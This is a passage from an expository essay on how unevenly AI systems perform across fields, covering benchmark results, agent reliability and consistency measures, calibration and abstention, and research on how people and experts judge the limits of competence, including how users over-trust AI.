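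Illingworth thinks the gap shrank because somebody turned clock reading into a benchmark, and the task has right answers and an endless supply of labelled examples. This fits Karpathy's view that models improve where a program can check the answers and companies care about the result. But the experiment by Fu and colleagues suggests that more examples were not enough for earlier models.

A claim about what AI can't do should specify the model and the date. In March 2026, only one model could read half of all clocks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which then led the Arena leaderboard, a ranking of models by people's votes on their answers, read 8.9 per cent of them.

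By October 2026 researchers were using AI systems to read clocks. *It's Always 10:10* (2026) tested whether image generators could draw clocks showing particular times, and AI systems read the dials without being given the requested times. Agreement on individual dials was 96.0 and 97.3 per cent, though the scoring accepted a minute hand up to five minutes out. The image generators were much less reliable, and drew all three clocks correctly in only 34 per cent of images. If their mistakes on the three clocks were independent, they drew each one correctly about 70 per cent of the time.

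### Results across fields

Researchers test other fields in very different ways. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 contains original mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days. QbitAI (2026), a Chinese technology news outlet, reported the latest result in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. For coding, Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) gives Google's results on 30 programming tasks. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, TaxEval v2 contains questions about tax, and OSWorld consists of tasks on a computer desktop. The figures for these three and for household robots come from Stanford HAI.

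AA-AnalystAgent tests whether a model can find answers in real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport. OpenAI supplied the score reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). In *DynaPix* (2026), people and models choose which of four candidates shows a simulated scene after a given length of time.

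| Test | Date of result | People | AI result | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | September 2026 | None given | GPT-6 Astra, 97.6% | Single answers |
| Android LLM Benchmark 2.0 (coding) | November 2026 | None given | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 40.0% | Average over repeated runs |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 2025 | 81.2% (experts) | Best model, 93% | Single answers |
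| TaxEval v2 (tax) | Early 2026 | None given | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 77.1% | Single answers |
| AA-AnalystAgent (office analysis) | November 2026 | None given | GPT-6.2 Astra, 62.5% | Right on all five attempts |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 2025 | 72.4% | Best agent, 66.3% | Tasks completed |
| DynaPix, elapsed time (vision) | August 2026 | 83.3% | Best model, 27.3% | Single choices from four |
| Household tasks (robots) | 2025 | None given | 12% | Tasks completed |

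These percentages can't rank the fields, because the designers of each test decided how hard to make it. The gap between AI systems and people is more informative, but only three of the tests include a human score. AI systems were 12 points ahead of experts on the science questions, 6 points behind people on computer tasks and 56 points behind at judging elapsed time. The last gap is based on three people and 59 questions, only some of which concerned elapsed time. Still, the best model scored barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. On questions tied to an event instead of a length of time, people did no better than the models.

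FrontierMath Tier 4 no longer separates the best models from one another, though the top score was only 31.3 per cent at the end of 2025. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 per cent of the problems across all FrontierMath tiers, so part of the rise in scores may come from the corrections.

Scoring only final answers can also overstate mathematical skill, because flawed reasoning sometimes leads to a right answer. In December 2025 the highest accuracy on MathArena, which uses problems from new competitions, was 97 per cent. On IMO-ProofBench, where models must write complete proofs, GPT-5.2 scored 35.7 per cent, although another system, Aletheia, scored 91.9 per cent.

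In coding, a program can be nearly finished and still fail. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 80.9 per cent of the way to a complete solution on average but resolved 40.0 per cent of the Android tasks. In September, Android Developers had listed GPT-6 Astra with an average completion of 82.2 per cent and a pass rate of 28.0 per cent. With 30 tasks, the margins of error are wide (24 to 56 per cent for Sonnet 5.5 and 13 to 42 per cent for Astra), so chance could explain the difference in pass rates.

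In 2025 the best models beat experts on GPQA Diamond, but the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of much harder academic questions, was 38.3 per cent. A year earlier it was under 10 per cent.

Models also have stronger and weaker subjects within science. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked models for as many different ideas as they could give in response to 155 scientific questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best in neuroscience and worse in fundamental physics, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was strong in condensed-matter physics and weaker in nanoscience. Different models excelled in different subjects, which can't be explained by the fact that some subjects may invite more ideas than others. However, these are old models, and another language model judged the ideas, which only had to be coherent and different from one another.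 The number of ideas is a poor guide to how many would work in a laboratory, or to how reliable the model is on facts.

How well a model performs in finance also depends heavily on the task. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, led Stanford HAI's comparison on questions about long credit agreements, with 68.3 per cent. On tasks typical of a junior financial analyst, it came last with 50.6 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 led with 63.3 per cent.

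The newest result in law is hard to interpret. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as many assignments as Claude Fable 5.2 on Harvey LAB-AA, which tests whether a model can find the relevant facts in several documents and apply them. A submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero, which is a sensible standard for legal work. But "twice as many" could mean 80 per cent against 40 or 10 per cent against 5, and a law firm needs the actual pass rate to decide how much to check the work.

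Models from different companies can differ widely on the same simple pictures, so one model's result may be a poor guide to how well others will do. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether models could tell which way each symbol pointed on charts like those at an optician's. In the models' fast mode, GPT was right 97.0 per cent of the time, Claude 76.3, Grok 64.1 and Gemini 43.0. With more time to reason, Grok rose to 96.6 per cent and GPT fell slightly to 93.3.

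AI's reliability varies just as much across physical tasks. Robots complete 89.4 per cent of the tasks on RLBench, a set of simulated exercises in handling objects, but only 12 per cent of household tasks. Waymo's driverless cars were making about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities by the end of 2025. They drove mostly in good weather, and people off-site could take over when necessary.

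### How far computer use lagged behind

In July 2025 METR compared fields by time horizon, to account for differences in task length between tests. It took existing scores from nine benchmarks and estimated how long the tasks take people. Where results were available for separate tasks or levels of difficulty, METR fitted its usual curve to them. Where there was only an overall score, it assumed the average slope from its software tasks and looked for the horizon that would produce that score. For example, if half the tasks on a test take people 4 minutes, the other half take 16, and a model completes 50 per cent of them, its horizon is 8 minutes, which is twice 4 and half of 16.

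A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time. Horizons for software, competition mathematics and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes, and they were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use, which involves working with windows, menus and web pages, were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a 100-minute horizon in programming would have a horizon of only about one to two and a half minutes in computer use.

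Poor mouse control probably explains part of this lag. The OSWorld paper found inaccurate clicks in more than 75 per cent of the 550 failed attempts it examined. The agents often planned the right steps and then missed the button. But horizons were also short on WebArena, which gives agents the underlying structure of a web page and not just a picture of it, so mouse control is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

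Computer-use horizons were growing about as fast as software horizons, but from a much lower starting point. METR put computer use about two years behind. This fits its other figures, since a 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, which take just under two years at one doubling every four months. Tesla's driving software was improving much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months.

All of these estimates were rough. Thomas Kwa of METR estimated how long people take on one set of mathematics problems by timing himself on 28 of them, four of which he got wrong. For some of the coding problems, he relied on how long similar ones had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. Such errors could easily change a horizon by a factor of two, but they are unlikely to explain a 40- to 100-fold gap.

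METR could not tell whether fields with short horizons would catch up, because it had data on so few of them. Scores on OSWorld have since come close to the human score. This is some evidence of catching up, but people can do most OSWorld tasks in minutes, so the test can't show whether agents could handle a day's work on a computer. Meanwhile, the horizon for software reached 16 hours in the figures Mineault and colleagues used.

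Results on newer tests of computer use are mixed. On OSWorld 2.0, an agent called Sai scored 73 per cent in August 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.57 per cent, according to *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026). OSWorld 2.0 is a different test from the original OSWorld, so its scores can't be added to the earlier trend. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) describes a benchmark published on 27 November that covers Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. Agents still fell well short of people on long tasks, and they performed better on some platforms than on others.

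### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 62.5 per cent on AA-AnalystAgent counts only the questions it got right on all five attempts. Its success rate on a single attempt must be at least 62.5 per cent, and could be as high as 92.5 per cent if it got each of the remaining questions right four times out of five. The single-attempt rate matters to an office that runs each query once, but an office that runs the same query every month needs the model to be right every time.

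Two agents with the same success rate can also fail in different ways. One may always fail at the same tasks, so its users learn to do those themselves, while the other may fail at random. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure such differences in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They borrowed four qualities from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where an average success rate is not enough to certify a system: consistency across runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure and limits on the harm a failure does. They call these qualities reliability, a broader meaning than the share of judgements that are correct.

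Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web and working with files. The other set, from τ-bench, has 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight booking or issuing a refund. It originally had 50, but the other 24 contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, changed the format of the data and made some of the agents' tools fail.

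They measured the consistency of the outcomes with this formula:

C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of the five attempts that succeed on a task. The score for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and close to 0 if it succeeds about half the time. Suppose two agents each have a success rate of 60 per cent. If one always completes the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the other 40, its consistency is 1. If the other has a 60 per cent chance on every task, its consistency over many attempts is 0.2², or 0.04. With five attempts per task, it would score about 0.23 on average, because luck makes some tasks look more consistent than they are.

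Consistency remained low even in the newest models. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents usually chose similar kinds of action each time but varied the order, and that they often failed at tasks they had completed on another attempt. The overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly over 24 months of new models. The score rose moderately on customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the GAIA benchmark. The researchers suggest this is because customer-service tasks are more structured, so there are fewer ways to go wrong.

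The formula partly explains the slow improvement. An agent that always fails every task scores 1 for consistency, while a better version that succeeds half the time on each task scores 0. This may also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models can do a task in more ways and so vary more from run to run. Both explanations could be true. A consistency score means little unless it is reported with the success rate.

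Most agents coped well when a tool failed or data arrived in a new format, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". The latest models were generally a little better at this. The researchers tested only a limited range of faults and formats, and only one agent setup for each set of tasks, so agents may well fail in other ways in a real office.

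Other tests have found the same sensitivity. When researchers used Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, it was right on the eye charts 98.6 per cent of the time with full instructions and 50.1 per cent with shorter ones. Stanford HAI reports a 2025 study by Corrêa and colleagues that compared GPT-5 with LAMA, a conventional planning program, on 360 puzzles such as stacking blocks in a given order. GPT-5 solved 205 and LAMA solved 204. When the researchers scrambled the descriptions without changing the underlying problems, LAMA still solved 204, but GPT-5 solved 152.

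The software around a model can make just as much difference. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games whose rules players must work out, and people can solve all of them. The best AI score was 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that included OpenAI's features for managing what information stays available to the model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The standard score allows a fairer comparison between companies' models, but a customer who will use OpenAI's features may learn more from the other score if her work resembles the games.

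How consistent an agent needs to be depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent which succeeds at 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant, because somebody reviews its work. The same agent would be unacceptable if it issued refunds by itself.

### Different parts of one research job

OpenAI's estimates for its research agents vary widely even within the work of an AI laboratory. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, in October 2026 the agents completed without human intervention 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

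The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when monitoring the training of new models, but only 25 per cent of the time when writing the software that runs finished models for users. Between August and October they succeeded at 69 per cent of communication tasks, 58 per cent of analytical tasks and 43 per cent of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. TechRadar adds that work that seems finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

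Research can be well engineered and still fail to answer its question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly.

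Karpathy's point about checkable work could explain the agents' uneven performance, since a computer can test a program but can't easily judge whether an experiment was worth running. But two case studies are too few to establish this. The original authors knew the questions better than almost anyone, but they may have been hard on answers that differed from their own.

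## How well people and AI systems recognise the limits of competence

OpenAI's agents complete about a third of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A manager could make good use of such an agent if it reliably flagged its failures, but otherwise someone has to check all its work. Similarly, a doctor who is wrong about one patient in ten does much less harm if she is unsure about that patient and sends him to a specialist.

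### Two ways to score confidence

To measure calibration, researchers collect a set of answers with a stated confidence for each, group the answers by confidence, and compare each group's confidence with its hit rate, the share of answers that were right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and gives larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ (n_b/N) × |hit rate_b − confidence_b|

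Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a woman answers 100 quiz questions (the figures are invented):

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Hit rate | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points | 1 point |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points | 3 points |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points | 10 points |

Her calibration error is 14 percentage points. The error would be close to zero for weather forecasters' stated chances of rain and much larger for the physicians who overestimated pneumonia.

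Someone can have a low calibration error and still be unable to tell her right answers from her wrong ones. If the woman in the table had put her confidence at 64 per cent on every question, her calibration would have been perfect, because she got 64 per cent right, but her confidence would not have helped anyone decide which answers to check. Researchers measure this ability separately and call it discrimination. The score, which Zhou and colleagues also used for their predictors, is how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. Someone equally confident in every answer scores 0.5, and the woman scores 0.57, which is only slightly better.

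Suppose a man is 90 per cent confident of all his right answers and 80 per cent confident of all his wrong ones. His discrimination is perfect, but if 64 per cent of his answers are right, his calibration error is 35 points. Anyone who has seen his record can correct for this by discarding the answers he gives at 80 per cent. Adjusting the numbers would not help if his confidence did not already distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

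The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, with a right answer counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The woman in the table scores 0.25. She would have scored 0.23 by saying 64 per cent every time, because her overconfidence raised her score by more than her slight discrimination lowered it.

### The Dunning–Kruger dispute

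The best-known claim about people's knowledge of their own limits is that the least competent overestimate themselves the most. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, first tested this by asking 65 Cornell University students to rate how funny 30 jokes were. They scored the students by how well their ratings matched those of professional comedians. The students also estimated how their own ability to recognise what is funny ranked among Cornell students. The lowest-scoring quarter came on average at the 12th percentile of the group but put themselves at the 58th. Across the paper's four studies, which also covered grammar and logic, the lowest quarter put themselves at the 62nd.

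Kruger and Dunning argue that people often need the same knowledge to get something right as to see that they have got it wrong. Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar makes mistakes and can't spot them in their own writing or anyone else's. In support of this, they found that training poor performers in logic helped them recognise how limited their ability had been.

Critics replied that the pattern would appear even if everyone were equally good at judging themselves. Students' self-estimates are only loosely related to their scores, so people with extreme scores will tend to have less extreme self-estimates, an effect called regression to the mean. Kruger and Dunning conceded that this "virtually guarantees" some overestimation at the bottom, but argued that regression alone would make the best students misjudge themselves as badly as the worst, and the best were much more accurate.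 In 2002 Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller pointed out that regression would produce this difference when combined with most people's belief that they are better than average. That belief raises everyone's estimate, which increases the error at the bottom and reduces it at the top.

The figures from the joke study fit this criticism very well. The students' average self-rating was 66, and its correlation with their actual rank was 0.39. The statistical test that Kruger and Dunning report implies that the self-ratings had a standard deviation of about 18 points, compared with about 29 for the actual ranks. A straight line through the data therefore has a slope of 0.39 × 18/29, or about 0.25:

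expected self-rating = 66 + 0.25 × (actual rank − 50)

For a student at the 12th percentile, the line predicts a self-estimate at the 56th or 57th percentile, and the lowest quarter's estimate was the 58th. The line applies the same rule to every student, so the joke study alone gives no evidence that the weakest students are especially bad at judging themselves. It also doesn't show whether the slope is so shallow because the test was unreliable, because students had little idea where they stood, or both.

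Ranking oneself also requires knowing how other people did. According to Scientific American, when the students in the logic study estimated their own scores instead, both the lowest and top quarters thought they had got about 14 of 20 questions right. The lowest quarter had averaged 10 and the top quarter 17, so they were off by 20 and 15 percentage points, which is a good deal less dramatic than the errors in their rankings.

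Later studies tested whether poor performers have a deficit in judging their own performance that regression to the mean and general optimism could not explain. In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski gave 929 people an intelligence test and found no clear sign of such a deficit. Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths got a different result in 2021, when they tested several thousand people on grammar and logic. In the statistical model that best fitted their data, poor performers were less able to tell whether a particular answer was right.

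A modest version of Kruger and Dunning's claim therefore holds. People who are bad at something are probably worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, at least in subjects like grammar, but this adds less to their overestimation than the original graphs suggest. The popular version, in which the least competent are the most confident, has no support even in the joke study, where students with better scores tended to rate themselves higher.

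### Why a wrong answer can feel right

People generally choose the answer that seems best to them. Kruger and Dunning point out that someone who doesn't notice a mistake will therefore assume he has done well. Nothing seemed wrong to him, just as nothing seems wrong to someone who really has done well.

Asher Koriat, an Israeli psychologist, has argued that confidence reflects how consistently the things that come to mind favour one answer. Confidence is usually a good guide to accuracy, since most of what people remember about a subject is true and relevant. It misleads them when what they remember favours a wrong answer. For example, nearly everything a foreigner knows about Australia makes Sydney seem a likelier capital than Canberra, so he may be very sure the capital is Sydney. Koriat found that on questions most people get wrong, those who give the wrong answer tend to be more confident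 than those who give the right one.

Knowing something about a subject can make people worse at recognising where their knowledge ends. In 2015 Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked people how familiar they were with a list of financial terms, including some the researchers had made up, such as "annualised credit". People who thought they knew a lot about personal finance were more likely to claim that they knew the invented terms. In another experiment, an easy geography quiz made people feel knowledgeable, and they then claimed to have heard of more places that do not exist.

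Some weaknesses are easy to notice. A person who can't play the violin hears it at once, because recognising bad playing takes far less skill than playing well. Confidence is most misleading where recognising an error takes nearly as much skill as avoiding it, as in grammar, diagnosis or proof, and where nobody else points the error out.

### Experts outside their own field

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, and later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Researchers tested the treatment and found that it did neither. Pauling then accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) uses his case to introduce a common failing, in which experts in one field pass judgement in another where they lack expertise.

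Ballantyne objects to experts giving confident opinions on questions outside their field, but not to their looking into those questions. He defines an expert as someone with enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence. A trespasser may lack either or both. Pauling's trespassing is easy to recognise, but trespassing is harder to notice when a question belongs to several fields at once. To explain the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, for example, researchers draw on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, and hardly anyone is an expert in all four.

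A trespasser might defend herself by arguing that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. That is a fair reply to astrologers, but an outsider is badly placed to tell a worthless field from one she doesn't understand, and Ballantyne notes that researchers readily dismiss work they take no part in. She might instead claim that her own field's evidence settles the question, but then she must explain why others still dispute it.

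Ballantyne expects trespassers to defend themselves most often by saying that their skills carry over. Sometimes they do. In a 1941 experiment, boys fired a BB gun at an underwater target, which appeared to be in the wrong place because water bends light. The boys who had first learned about refraction needed fewer shots to adjust when the experimenters changed the depth. In a 1991 study by Samuel Wineburg, historians who did not specialise in America interpreted documents about the Battle of Lexington better than high-school students did, though not as well as specialists in American history.

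In each of these successes, the new task had the same underlying structure as the old one, and the boys had also learned the principle that connected the two. Ballantyne therefore thinks that an expert should not assume her skill has transferred unless she knows of such a shared structure or has a record of good judgement in the new field.

An expert can legitimately cross into another field in several ways. She can learn the field, as the philosopher Alfred Mele did with the neuroscience of free will. She can limit herself to the part of the question that belongs to her own field, or make a conditional claim, such as "if the geologists are right about the date, this theory is wrong". Or she can work with someone from the other field who can object. Ballantyne compares such a colleague to a right of way across private land.

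Critics think he makes the boundaries too strict. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* argues that he ignores the benefits of trespassing and never settles who decides which field a question belongs to. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers allow, but add that an outsider must also have a good sense of when to defer, and to whom.

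Levy and Varley's condition seems right. A statistician doesn't need a medical degree to point out that a medical trial measured forty outcomes and reported only the one that improved, because that is a statistical error. She would be trespassing if she then recommended a different treatment. Useful outsiders often differ from cranks in being able to say exactly which part of the question their training covers.

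Ballantyne attributes trespassers' confidence to the Dunning–Kruger effect, which he calls well confirmed. The invented financial terms are better evidence for his purpose. This is because Pauling was knowledgeable, and the danger for such people is that they feel knowledgeable a little beyond what they know.

### Choosing between experts

A patient whose two specialists disagree has to judge their competence without sharing it. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) sets out five kinds of evidence a layperson can use: the experts' arguments, the opinions of other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

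A layperson usually can't tell whether the premises of a technical argument are true. But if one of two specialists answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. The evidence is weak, as Goldman admits, because a practised debater or a well-coached witness can give the same impression. It is weaker still with a language model, which can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection.

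She could also count how many experts are on each side. Goldman uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to show when this works. If experts X and Y both believe a claim H, then

odds on H = earlier odds × P(X believes H | H true)/P(X believes H | H false) × P(Y believes H | X does, H true)/P(Y believes H | X does, H false)

Suppose each expert accepts 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones, and the patient starts with even odds on H. Hearing X's opinion multiplies the odds by 4, which makes H 80 per cent likely. If Y reached the same opinion independently, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. But if Y repeats whatever X believes, the last fraction is 1 and H remains 80 per cent likely. Y's agreement also adds nothing if he follows X only 40 per cent of the time, whether or not X is right, because the fraction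 is then 0.4/0.4.

Counting the experts who agree can therefore be badly misleading. A guru and ten devoted followers count as one expert, so two independent experts who disagree would outweigh all eleven. The same problem arises when someone asks several AI systems the same question. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

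Credentials are a record of other experts' opinions, since a degree shows that qualified people thought the candidate had mastered their methods. They are weak evidence of expertise if the methods do not work. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals in the United States had much less expertise than their impressive credentials implied.

A layperson can often find out about an expert's interests. Goldman describes a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports paid for by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those paid for by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may also choose to fund research on their more promising drugs. Knowing about experts' interests doesn't help if both experts have something to gain, or if a whole field shares a bias,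 for instance because everyone in it depends on the same source of money.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A layperson can check some of them without working out the right answers herself, because an answer that only experts can work out today may become obvious to everybody later. Few people can calculate whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether the car starts after the mechanic has repaired it. A long run of such successes is unlikely to be luck, because there are so many ways to get a repair wrong.

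But track records are often unavailable. Jurors can't look up how often an expert witness has been right, and in some fields the results arrive decades later or never. Goldman's partial answer is that experts with proven records can vouch for the people they train. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and challenges the approach of choosing between conflicting experts by assessing their reliability. That challenge seems too strong for car repairs, but in many public disputes the layperson's best course may well be to remain uncertain.

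### AI systems' confidence and abstention

Early chat systems were badly overconfident when they stated their confidence in words. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which models' stated confidence was mostly between 80 and 100 per cent, regardless of their accuracy. The training that followed pretraining was partly responsible. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's calibration error on a broad knowledge test was under 1 percentage point after pretraining, when researchers read the probabilities directly from the model, and about 7 points after the training that turned it into an assistant.

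The problem looked worse on very hard questions. Margondai and colleagues report that leading models' calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam at first exceeded 70 percentage points. GPT-5 later had an error of about 50 points and answered about a quarter of the questions correctly. The people who built the test had kept only questions that the models of the time got wrong, which was bound to make those models look overconfident. This selection explains less of the error for GPT-5, which came later.

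In more recent measurements, Rabanser and colleagues also asked their agents to rate their confidence after finishing each task. Calibration had improved noticeably in the recent models, and Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination had generally improved on customer-service tasks, but not on GAIA's web and file tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. If such an agent answers a hundred research queries, its confidence ratings may now give the user a fair idea of how many answers are wrong, but not much help in finding them.

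Faulty tests can make a model look overconfident when it isn't. When Rabanser and colleagues removed faulty customer-service tasks, calibration improved because agents that were confident and right were no longer marked wrong. On the GAIA tasks, both calibration and discrimination were somewhat worse on the harder questions, where users need them most.

A system can also show that it recognises a limit by abstaining, which means declining to answer. OpenAI compared two of its smaller models in 2025 on short factual questions:

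| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini first, even though o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the other model. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that this kind of scoring is a major reason why models make things up, because a model can earn a point by guessing but not by admitting that it doesn't know.

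Training models to reason has not reliably taught them when to abstain from answering. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on questions that had no proper answer, for example because a necessary fact was missing. Extra training in reasoning made models 24 per cent worse at abstaining on average, and they got worse even in mathematics and science, where such training usually helps most.

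The clearest breakdown by subject comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that the testing company Artificial Analysis published in November 2025. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for abstaining. The company converts the total to a scale from −100 to 100. Only three models in the original comparison scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Claude led in law, software engineering and the humanities, while GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science and mathematics. A model that is fairly reliable on contract law may therefore be a poor choice for questions about drug doses.

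These scores depend on both knowledge and restraint, but a model can score well through knowledge alone. Gemini 3 Pro, released the same month, took the lead with a score of about 13 because it knew more, answering 53 per cent of the questions correctly. When it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88 per cent of the time, so users had little warning that it did not know.

Good calibration in one field carries over to others only in part. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. The predictions were still somewhat informative on new kinds of question, but the probabilities were no longer accurate. Mehul Damani and colleagues (2025) had more success by rewarding a small model for good Brier scores as well as right answers. Its calibration improved even on subjects outside its training, whereas rewarding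 only right answers made calibration worse. But the results of Rabanser and colleagues show that a recent model can improve at identifying its failures in one kind of work and not in another, so a company should test this ability on its own tasks.

Margondai and colleagues conclude that human experts typically know the boundaries of their competence in a way that current models do not. As a general claim, this overstates how well experts know their limits. Kahneman, for example, was sure of his assessments of officer candidates, which were worthless. But people do seem to learn more than models from an obvious failure. In a 2025 study by Trent Cash and colleagues, Google's Gemini tried to identify 20 drawings and got fewer than one right on average, then estimated that it had got about 14. People who did badly on the same kind of task lowered their estimates afterwards. The models in that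 study are now old, so the size of the error is mainly of historical interest.

### Where people expect AI to succeed

If a system doesn't signal its limits, its users have to guess them. In a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested how well professionals do this. They randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it.

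About half of the consultants worked on 18 small tasks that involved inventing and marketing a new kind of shoe. Those with GPT-4 completed 12 per cent more tasks, worked 25 per cent faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40 per cent better. The weaker consultants gained the most from using GPT-4.

The other consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands had the best prospects for growth, a task the researchers had designed to be beyond GPT-4's ability. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything needed, but notes from interviews with managers showed that a simple reading of it was misleading. About 84 per cent of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70 per cent of those with GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those who had also received the introduction. Overall, the AI users were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Graders nevertheless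 thought the AI users' recommendations, including the wrong ones, were better written.

The researchers picked a single task on which they expected GPT-4 to mislead people, so the 19 points do not show how much AI usually lowers people's performance on hard tasks. A current model might well solve this one. The introduction may have made people trust GPT-4 too much, but with around 125 consultants in each group, the 10-point difference could also be due to chance. The more lasting result is that experienced consultants did not recognise which of two ordinary-looking business tasks they should have done without AI.

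Margondai and colleagues discuss a 2024 analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 other experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Most of the experiments used simpler systems than today's language models, and the results varied enormously.

One reason for such failures is that people generalise about AI as they would about other people. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) showed people how a person or a model had answered one question and asked whether this changed their view of how the same person or model would do on another. They collected about 19,000 such judgements across 79 kinds of task. If a colleague can solve a problem in university physics, it is reasonable to trust her arithmetic, but the same inference about a language model may be wrong. When mistakes had serious consequences, larger models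 such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them, because the larger models' good answers had encouraged people to trust them on questions they could not handle.

Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found a similar error in 2024. People overestimated how well AI would do on problems that humans find easy and underestimated how well it would do on problems that humans find hard. Mineault and colleagues think such intuitions fail because people and models reach their answers by different processes. Even a novice programmer, for instance, would probably have noticed the illegal positions in the models' chess programs. Such misjudgements make it hard to use a system selectively, as the better-informed user in Gans's model does.

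The way a language model words its answers can mislead people about how accurate they are. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people answers with explanations by language models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. The standard explanations did not convey the model's own probabilities for its answers. When the researchers changed the wording to express doubt where those probabilities were low, people judged more accurately how likely the answers were to be correct.

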